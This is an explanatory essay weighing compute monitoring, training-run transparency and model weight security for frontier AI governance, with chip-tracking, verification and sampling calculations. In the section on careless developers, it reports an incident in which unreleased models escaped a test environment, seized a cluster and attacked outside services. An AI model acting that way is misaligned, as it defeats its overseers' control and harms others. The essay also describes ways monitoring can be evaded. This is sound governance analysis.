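# Compute monitoring, training-run transparency and model weight security: which should frontier AI governance put first?

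## What compute monitoring, training-run transparency and weight security each do

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and technical checks that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals for it often include three measures. Compute monitoring tracks AI chips, data centres and their use, so that outsiders know who is training large models. Training-run transparency means that a developer tells a government, auditors or the public what it is training, how capable the model is and what risks the developer has found. Model weight security aims to stop outsiders, insiders or AI systems from copying or tampering with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

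In late 2026, the U.S. Congress had bills on training-run transparency and weight security, and one that came close to compute monitoring. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish safety frameworks, describe new models and report serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* would have the Director of the National Security Agency draw up strategies for defending AI technology against theft. The bill closest to compute monitoring, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China, but these checks would not reveal what the chips are computing. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker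 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Congress could pass all three measures, but they would draw on the same limited supply of skilled staff, money and political support.

### Training, weights and inference

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced models at the time of their development, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now.

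Such a model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. The weights start out close to random. During training, a program gives the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The whole computation, which repeats these steps an enormous number of times, is called a training run. Developers usually begin with pretraining on a broad range of text and other data, then continue with post-training, which improves skills such as reasoning and following instructions.

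Inference is the use of a trained model's weights to turn a user's request into an answer. In most current systems, this does not change the weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Position* that a smaller model can match a larger one, within limits, if its operator uses more computation for each answer. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on inference, although training is their main source.

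Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a quantity of work. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for speed, operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse. A common approximation, which engineers used in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is six operations per active parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

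training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A "parameter" here means a single weight. If a model with one trillion parameters uses all of them on every token, training it on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given size but doesn't shrink the file, because the developer must still store every weight.

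For scale, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in mid-2026 that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Compute monitoring

Compute monitoring tracks physical computing equipment and how customers use it. Chip makers, data-centre operators and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, do most of the work and report to a government agency or international body. Monitoring happens before and during a training run, earlier than the other two measures. It is meant to prevent a company or state from training a very capable model without anyone outside knowing.

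Compute monitoring is manageable because a few companies handle so much of the hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A monitor can start with sales records, then look for the sites where the chips end up. CeSIA's *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter, lists signs of large training runs, which can draw hundreds of megawatts, need substantial cooling and often new substations, and produce characteristic network traffic. Cloud providers can also check customers' identities, much as banks do when someone opens an account.

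The UN Scientific Advisory Board described how these measures could work together. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would confirm that the notification exists before supplying large-scale computing power. Requiring matching accounts from two parties with different interests is a first step towards verification, which means checking that a developer keeps to a rule without relying on its word.

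Outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of some data centres whose operators have reason to be discreet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) included an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But capacity gives little indication of what a data centre is used for. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's AI lab and Meta's together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A hall full of AI chips may be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions, or doing something unrelated to either. Power meters and network monitors narrow the possibilities, but to see the content of the computation, an inspector needs the developer's cooperation or new features in the chips.

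### Training-run transparency

In training-run transparency, the developer shares test results, known risks, safeguards, accidents and release plans. A regulator can receive this information in confidence, an auditor can check it against internal records, and the public can read a shortened version. Transparency is meant to let people outside the company respond when its staff know that a model is dangerous or that something has gone wrong with it.

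Disclosure could run from the planning of a training run until the model is retired, but actual proposals require it at particular moments. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would become a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations, a compute threshold like those in several earlier laws. Its report on the model's capabilities and risks would be due only before or at deployment. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, which matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it. A training run would therefore trigger duties under the bill, but outsiders would have limited knowledge of the run while it is happening.

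The practical advantage of published disclosure is speed. After examining OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law line by line, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that disclosure is the part Congress could set up soonest, because companies and existing laws already supply templates. She was less satisfied with who controls the contents. Under OpenAI's draft, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how it followed that framework, and decide what to redact on grounds of security or trade secrecy. An annual audit would test whether the company kept to its framework, not whether its report left something out. Khan recommends that developers file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over redactions. Without these safeguards,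 transparency depends heavily on the developer's candour.

### Model weight security

Weight security is mainly the job of the developer's security engineers and of whoever runs the data centres where the weights sit. Governments can help by sharing intelligence about attackers, vetting staff and providing technical guidance. The U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), the Senate's version of the security bill, lists weight protection and personnel vetting among the subjects such guidance should cover. Weight security protects one particular set of numbers. These become worth stealing partway through the training run, when partly trained versions already have useful abilities, and remain so for as long as the model is better than what a thief could get elsewhere.

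Weight security is meant to prevent others from running the model without safeguards or supervision. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, but these controls don't apply to someone who has a copy of the weights. RAND identified only two other things a thief needs: enough computing power for inference, and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which an expert might work out from the weights themselves. Building the same model without stealing it would require the data, the know-how and the whole training run.

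Most people who use a model, including most of the company's employees, never need to read the weights in full, so a developer can protect them behind an interface that returns answers and offers no way to copy the file. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical frontier company whose protections include limits on outgoing data, a rule that more than one person must approve access to the most sensitive assets, physical security keys, separated networks and a list of the only programs allowed to run. The paper bases this description on company documents and other published material, and rates the protection as meaningful but short of the maximum. RAND grades such protection on five levels, according to the attacker it could stop.

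A model's abilities can also spread without theft of its weights. RAND's study did not cover training data, source code or architecture, and if a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, guarding the copies becomes pointless.

### How large a training run is, and how small a file

An example shows why compute monitoring and weight security appeal to different people. Its figures are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

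A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run would take one chip almost 8,000 years, or roughly 29,000 chips 100 days.

The assumed speed is realistic for 2026, though somewhat slow for the newest chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports tests in which Nvidia's older H100 chip sustained between 3.2 and 3.7 × 10^14 operations a second and the newer GB300 reached 12.3 × 10^14. At the GB300's speed, the developer would need only 9,400 chips. But the GB300 tests used at most 256 chips and the best settings the engineers could find, and real projects lose time. The training run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* averaged 18 to 21% of the theoretical peak of the B300, a chip of the same generation, or 4 to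 4.7 × 10^14 operations a second. At any of these speeds, the developer needs many thousands of specialised chips for more than three months.

The weights of a finished model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Two bytes per parameter is the usual format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where a 70-billion-parameter model comes to 140 gigabytes. Sending the 2 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

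The case for monitoring rests on the first calculation. Inspectors could trace thousands of chips through their manufacturer, buyer, location and electricity bills, and the chips stay in place long enough that an inspector arriving on day 60 would find them still running. A developer who could spread the run efficiently over many small sites would be harder to detect but would still need at least as many chips.

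Four and a half hours leaves much less time to respond. The theft leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice it. The thief can make further copies at almost no cost, and no court order or software update can reach them all. Running the model takes very little hardware by comparison. Eleven of Nvidia's B200 chips, with 192 gigabytes of memory each, can hold all 2 terabytes, though a working service needs some spare memory. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

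The size of the weights also helps the defender, because two terabytes is hard to move out of a secured network unnoticed. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes eighteen and a half days, which gives the company a fair chance of detecting it before it finishes. The limit works only if every route out passes through it, so it would not stop an employee with access to the right machine from copying the weights onto a drive.

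### Three meanings of "first"

People who say that one of these measures should come first may mean that work on it should start earliest, that it should get the largest share of money and attention, or that the others cannot work until it is in place. These claims need different evidence. How early to start depends on how long the work takes and how soon the danger arrives. The share of effort depends on how much harm the next million dollars would avert. The claim that another measure depends on this one is wrong if that measure can work without it.

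Disputes about priority often mix claims about importance, timing and conceptual order. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made all three kinds of claim within a few paragraphs of his essay *Why Security Comes First*. He called protection against theft and tampering the highest AI policy priority. He urged companies to begin as soon as possible, because secure chips, secure data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than the gap between one generation of models and the next. He also gave security "conceptual precedence", on the ground that nobody can govern a technology that does not stay in one place. He conceded that in reality everyone should be working on several things at once.

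Long lead times are a good reason to start a project early, but they don't require it to be large. The argument about precedence is weaker than it seems. A stolen model is beyond the reach of rules that bind its developer, but a government can still require that developer to disclose what it is training next, and the theft makes the data centre no harder to detect.

People can also mistake the quickest measure for the most important one. Khan described OpenAI's proposal as a list of duties that actually have to happen in order, with prerequisites it does not state. Its evaluations and audits rely on test methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist, while the clause that would override state laws could take effect at once. She warned that if Congress enacted the easy parts first, working state rules could disappear before the federal ones could work.

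The UN Scientific Advisory Board expected that it would take a few years to develop checks built into AI chips and install them on enough of the world's hardware. It therefore proposed starting with tamper-resistant records and developers' own reports. Under that plan, a form of transparency would come first, even though the aim is to verify compute and most of the engineering effort would go into the chips.

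## The case for securing model weights first

The argument for putting weight security first is that nobody can recall a copied file, and preventing the copying takes years of work on chips, buildings and staff vetting. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes this argument in *Why Security Comes First*. The essay probably dates from the weeks around New Year 2025. Brundage addressed the "incoming Trump administration", which took office on 20 January 2025, and mentioned AI systems that beat all but a few hundred people at competitive programming, a level OpenAI first announced in December 2024. The essay is also missing from his list of posts from 15 January onwards.

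His claim in the text is narrower than the subtitle's phrase about the highest AI policy priority. He called security one of his "top few" priorities and more urgent than safety, by which he meant the absence of accidents. He did not compare it with compute monitoring or disclosure, and some of his reasons are weaker in that comparison.

### Years behind the need

Brundage began with timing, citing RAND's 2024 study to argue that frontier companies were years away from being able to stop well-resourced Chinese or Russian operations, even if the companies tried hard. He hoped the experts were too pessimistic, like those who expected COVID vaccines to take many years, but admitted he had no solid basis for this hope. RAND itself advised that if AI became much more capable within a few years, sufficient security would need investment "starting today".

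AI has since become much more capable, and attackers can use it too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The essay's proposals start with models that companies have built but not released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also places the main risk there. If that is right, models need protection before they are released.

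### What theft does to other rules

Brundage's claim that security has "conceptual precedence" covers both who holds a model and whether it has been tampered with. Regulators who want to agree on careful safety practices with everyone who holds a model need to know who the holders are, and theft adds holders they don't know about. A developer also cannot vouch for a model's behaviour if intruders can alter the model or poison its training data.

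These points mean that governments need strong protection in place before a model exists that could do serious harm if stolen. They can start counting chips and asking developers for reports before then, because the theft of a weak model costs its owner money but leaves everyone else about as safe as before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher and a much fiercer advocate of security, accepted this in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that weight security did not yet matter much, since GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them.

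The point about knowing whom to talk to supports monitoring at least as well as security. A government can find out who is able to train or run large models by tracking chips, but it learns nothing about other companies by guarding one company's weights. A few months later, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage himself suggested tracking high-end computing hardware to identify the leading developers.

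The theft Aschenbrenner feared most was a rival state stealing a model that can do AI research just as its owner is about to use it to build much stronger ones. The rival could then do the same, and the owner would lose its lead. He concluded that without better security, basically nothing else anyone did on competition or safety would matter.

That conclusion leaves out how much compute the thief has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in August 2026 that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. If the stolen model could produce a successor in four months using all of its owner's compute, a thief with a tenth as much would need forty months for the same computation. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from this kind of theft, and monitoring helps to enforce them. Chip controls do much less against a thief who wants to use the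 model as it is, for example to attack computer networks, because that takes far fewer chips.

### Why companies protect too little

A company with weak security may never learn of a theft. Brundage pointed out that even if it does, the public may not, so the company loses neither customers nor reputation. Aschenbrenner cited a US indictment in which a Google employee was accused of copying confidential AI code into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. This was enough to avoid immediate detection, even though Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer.

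In a 2025 essay for IFP, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, described a worse case in which a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model and leaves it unused until a war. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company would have little commercial reason to look for it. Nevo and Brundage both added that a company that tightens security alone falls behind its competitors.

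Aschenbrenner thought the national interest was clear even if strict security slowed research by 10%. A country would do better to keep a lead that grows at 90% speed than to lose all of it. But companies may lose secrets despite strict measures, or keep them without. Let p be the chance of theft under ordinary security, q the chance under strict security and s the share of progress that strict security costs. If a theft destroys the whole benefit of the research, strict security is worthwhile when

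(1 − s)(1 − q) > 1 − p

A 10% slowdown is just worth accepting to reduce the chance of theft from 50% to 40%, because 0.9 × 0.6 is 0.54, compared with 0.5 with no slowdown and no added security. At a 50% slowdown, perfect security would only break even.

The result depends heavily on s, and public money could help most here. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), Brundage wrote that no company could accept a 50% slowdown, or a measure so irritating that its researchers left for a competitor. He wanted governments and philanthropists to make security less burdensome for everyone. His two priorities were confidential computing and published designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Confidential computing uses chip features that keep data encrypted while the chip works on it, but it did not yet scale to the largest models.

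The incentive argument is a good reason for governments to act but a poor one for putting security ahead of disclosure, because developers who hide a dangerous test result also leave others to bear the harm. Companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, as Nevo acknowledged, but no comparable commercial reason to publish evidence against their own products. Brundage judged security to be less well incentivised than safety, at least at the standard he wanted, but he added that he could not do the comparison justice.

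### Starting early and spending most

The strongest argument for putting security first is the time it takes to build. Brundage called much of security a problem of atoms and safety mostly a problem of bits. A reasonably safe AI system can help researchers make its successor safer, for instance by improving the training process, so some safety work can wait for better tools. Building data centres and granting security clearances can't be sped up as easily.

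Later evidence supports the part about safety research. IFP described an experiment on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. One success on a problem with a measurable score doesn't show that AI can do the rest of safety research. AI can also speed up the software side of security, which weakens the case for putting security first. Nevo's essay mentions company codebases of up to billions of lines, and IFP hopes that AI will translate large amounts of insecure code into safer programming languages. Work on hardware, buildings and vetting remains slow.

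Aschenbrenner expected that securing weights would take "many years" and require new hardware, very different data centres and repeated testing. He warned that a company that came close to superhuman AI without these would have to either press ahead with a model that China could steal or wait and lose its lead. He also thought that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown later.

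The longer a measure takes to put in place, the earlier work on it must start. Suppose that a model worth a major state's best efforts to steal will arrive in three years, and governments want all three measures in place by then. If security that can withstand such a state takes five years, checks built into chips take three and a disclosure law takes one, then work on security should have started two years ago, work on the chips should start today and the law can wait two years. These durations are invented, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board did expect the chip checks to take a few years. Lead time is therefore a fairly strong reason to start security before disclosure, but a much weaker reason to start it before the hardware side of monitoring.

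They also give little guidance on how much to spend. Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national sprint, led from the White House, towards SL5, the top security level on RAND's scale. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and continuing operations. The Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to harden existing software. Every quarter, intelligence agencies and military hackers would attack the protected systems using a hostile state's methods, including physical break-ins and a rogue employee's credentials. The government would first build small secure data centres that can run models but not pretrain them. These could protect a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training.

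Nevo described the aim as "optionality", meaning having the tools ready without necessarily deploying them all. This makes the first steps fairly cheap. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof-of-concept secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger version, while Nevo put the full-scale facilities at tens of billions.

A government can start with security without giving it the largest share of the budget. IFP's report recommends the security pilot as one of 23 measures, alongside transparency laws, a registry of AI chips and research on verification. The pilot would cost less than the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. The government would face a hard choice between security and the other measures only when deciding whether to build at full scale, and it could use the pilot's results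 to make that decision.

Even if the aim is only to keep the option of tightening security later, some measures have to be in daily use well before an emergency so that staff get used to them. A government can store a design for a secure chip until it needs one, but researchers who have never worked with restricted access will find that ordinary tasks fail, and they will ask for exceptions that weaken the system.

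### Weights or research secrets

Supporters of "security first" disagree about what to secure. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect algorithmic insights, the methods behind the models, years before model weights would need the same protection. He estimated that keeping these secrets from China could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, while export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies. He thought protection was feasible because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour-long conversation.

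By March 2025, Brundage had come to the opposite view about where to focus. People can remember an algorithmic insight and pass it on in a sentence or two, so protecting most such insights would be too burdensome. Weights are much easier to contain, so he proposed strict protection for the weights of the most capable or sensitive models and ordinary security for most of the rest.

The choice affects how much security interferes with everything else. Aschenbrenner's plan would require all research staff to hold clearances and work in secure government-style rooms under constant monitoring. Brundage thought requiring clearances for everyone was not viable, because American AI companies depend on so many non-citizens. His version leaves researchers freer to talk to each other and to outside assessors, and is easier to combine with disclosure.

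Aschenbrenner also predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. In August 2026, after that period had ended, IFP put the American lead in model capabilities at about eight months. This is only a rough test of the prediction, because Chinese companies may have obtained some of the secrets but lacked the chips to make full use of them.

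### A careless developer with good locks

Security against theft keeps a model with the company that trained it, but it does not help if that company tests the model badly or releases it with poor safeguards. IFP reported a July 2026 incident, involving no theft, in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

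Some security measures would help in such a case. Aschenbrenner argued for testing dangerous systems on computers with no outside connection, and IFP expects its proposed secure cluster to reduce the risk of escape. But a company still has to decide to test the model there and to act on what it finds.

Aschenbrenner's main answer to the problem of carelessness was that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make a model safe, while a lead of one or two months does not. That is true only if the leading company slows down when it finds a problem. It could instead use the lead to train a stronger model sooner, and outsiders could not tell which it was doing unless the company reported it. The lead may also be short. Where several companies are less than a year apart, protecting the leader's weights delays the spread of its model's abilities by less than a year.

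Strict security can also hold back research that would make models safer. Safety researchers often run many experiments on the newest model, and some need to examine its internal calculations in detail. Limits on access and outgoing data make both harder. If safety research slows more than work on new abilities, a well-guarded company could end up with a more dangerous model than a poorly guarded company would.

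Brundage was uneasy about this side of his argument because he disliked leaving safety until later. He conceded that everyone should "just be multi-tasking", which fits the lead-time argument well, since builders can begin slow projects while other people write disclosure rules.

### Brundage's later work

Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (January 2025) applied the ranking to a real set of rules. He wanted the European Union to stop asking developers for detailed methods and forecasts of future abilities, except where the law required it, until it had shown that it could keep this information safe. Otherwise, he argued, hackers would learn from its files whom to attack. He still wanted developers to report on their models' capabilities, goals, risks and safeguards. His proposal therefore put security before transparency for only part of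 the information, and he listed it among the recommendations he was least sure about. He also suggested matching protection to the value of the target, with SL5 as the eventual goal for models with billion-dollar budgets.

By June 2025, Brundage had dropped the ranking. His *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* treated safety and security together, saying that both need agreed standards, reasons for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. It listed chip tracking and incident reporting as further needs.

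He then founded an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies (Rozenshtein and Brundage, in *Scaling Laws*, April 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes that outside experts with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims together.

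## The case for monitoring large training runs first

Strong security keeps a model with its developer, but it doesn't help anyone outside the company learn what the developer is training next. People who prioritize compute monitoring think that governments should learn of a dangerous model before it exists, and that the training run is their best chance to do so.

The case for monitoring first builds on two papers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why hardware is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs. Miles Brundage, one of its co-authors, argued for putting security first about a year later.

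### Why start with the hardware

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. A large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the supply chain for AI chips with the goods on the international control list for nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

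Sastry and colleagues thought that waiting to regulate models until companies put them to use, as governments do with most products, was insufficient for the most severe risks. Running a single copy of a model takes few chips, so regulators cannot find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. A model could also cause severe harm with few users, for example by helping one person design a new pathogen. Supporters of weight security conclude from the difficulty of finding copies that companies must guard the weights, while Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments must also oversee how companies make the model.

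Belfield added that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Before that they need a stand-in for danger, and they can use planned training compute because they can know it in advance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, went further and proposed a "Compute Pause Button", worldwide chip controls that would prevent anyone from training above a fixed limit. They preferred a compute limit to one based on safety tests because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Their limit of 10^25 FLOP is very strict, since Belfield put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at twice that amount.

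This case assumes that more training compute brings more dangerous abilities. Belfield wrote that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working, algorithms became much more efficient or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

The best reason to begin monitoring early is the number of chips already sold. In 2023, Shavit warned that many existing chips lacked the security features his system needed, and that governments might be unable to refit or even locate them. His figures imply that the world had fewer than 2 million AI chips in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million. Each year of delay adds to the stock that a later system would have to find, although older chips matter less as newer ones get faster.

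### Finding the chips

Monitoring starts with a list of who owns which chips and where they are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. They reasoned that these may be hard to detect and that several small sites may be able to train one model together, while nearly all the chips come through a narrow supply chain.

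Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns them doesn't show where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres, which covers only large ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

Keeping such a list accurate is harder, because owners can resell chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. Shipping documents are the easiest to examine, but they are also the easiest to forge. Visits to data centres are far more reliable, though Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China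 and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The check can fail if someone extracts a chip's key, takes over one of the servers or uses unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. It also works only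 after the owner has installed the chip, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse.

Governments could have all of these checks soon, and some already use inspections. None of them reveals what a chip is computing.

### Knowing the customers

Most AI development takes place on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so a list of chip owners often identifies the cloud provider rather than the developer. Cloud providers' identity checks can identify the developer, especially if they cover who owns the customer and whether the customer is on a sanctions list. Companies already have the tools for these checks. The checks catch careless buyers more easily than determined ones, who can set up a front company with a plausible line of business.

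Providers also know roughly how much computing each customer does, because they usually bill by the chip-hour. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers use these records to work out each customer's total, which they would report to the government or to accredited auditors:

compute = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

A customer could evade a threshold by splitting a run among several providers. If it divided 10^26 FLOP equally among five, each would see only 2 × 10^25. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The legal basis is also incomplete, because US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government regulate it.

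### Reporting the run

Customer records show how much computing power someone has bought, and the developer reports what it is for. Belfield proposed that developers first be required to notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. Companies that refused would lose the right to accumulate enough chips for such a run.

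Governments can require notification without waiting for new technology, and several laws already attach duties to large runs. The regulator learns from a notice when to pay attention, but learns little about the finished model's abilities. A developer that wants to hide a run will not send a notice, so the regulator then has to rely on the owner lists and billing records to discover the unreported run.

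### Checking that declared use is real

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's chips did the work it declared, and they must rule out undeclared work in both known and unknown data centres. Anyone who wants to cheat will do so in whichever way is least likely to be detected.

In a known data centre, inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run by confirming that enough of the computing time went to permitted work. A site with 30,000 chips supplies 3 million chip-days in 100 days, slightly more than the 2.9 million needed for the run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example. If inspectors confirm that the site used 300,000 of those chip-days to serve customers, the remaining 2.7 million are too few for the run.

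Confirming that chips did the permitted work is the difficult part. In Shavit's design, a chip pauses at random moments while its built-in software copies the piece of the model in its memory. The chip records a hash of this copy, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Later, inspectors read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the developer which run produced them, and test whether the recorded training steps lead to those weights. A false record would have to lead to the same values out of an enormous number of possibilities, which Shavit thought would be very hard to arrange.

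This design still had several unsolved problems. Repeating a training run may not give exactly the same numbers, and repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. The chip's software also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would have had to exempt some chips.

Later designs place the recording equipment outside the chip, where owners could add it to hardware they already have. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the owner has to commit to its records before learning which ones inspectors will open, and the inspectors examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart favoured another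 approach, which limits what the chips can do in the first place. An operator would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. (Keeping track of every use of a finished model would also require security good enough to keep its weights in the building.)

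Most of this equipment isn't ready. Baker and colleagues listed six types of evidence that could each support verification independently: features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They judged that only the last three, which rely on people, could provide some assurance with little preparation, and even those work less well if everyone involved is loyal to the company or state. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of their methods needed years of research.

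### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose that someone has misused 1% of the chips on a complete list, and that inspectors choose 300 at random and recognise any misused chip they examine. Each choice has a 99% chance of landing on an innocent chip, so the chance of finding at least one misused chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

For any large stock of chips, the chance of catching misuse depends on the share of misused chips and hardly at all on the total number. If that share falls to 0.1%, a sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including a misused chip, and inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

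Shavit's calculation allows for chips that were part of the run but saved no fingerprint. The chance q that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away is

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−fT))

where H is the compute threshold, a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, T is the number of days, C is the total number of chips and f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The first part is the share of all chips that the run must occupy, and the second is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint. To detect the run with probability p, inspectors must check ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) chips.

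Shavit found that with 10 million chips in the world and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a 90% chance of detecting a training run within a month would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch. With 20 million chips and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same formula gives about 46,000 checks a year, or 46 inspectors.

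These results depend on how inspectors draw the sample. Suppose a million chips are split equally among 100 data centres, and the misused 1% fill one of them. A random sample of 300 chips from the whole list still has a 95% chance of including a misused chip. But if inspectors save on travel by visiting three random sites and checking 100 chips at each, they have only a 3% chance of choosing the right site. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposed sampling the world's chips as a single stock, which he thought practical only for the largest runs.

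Incomplete lists are worse. If the misused chips aren't on the list, inspectors will find nothing even if they check every chip that is.

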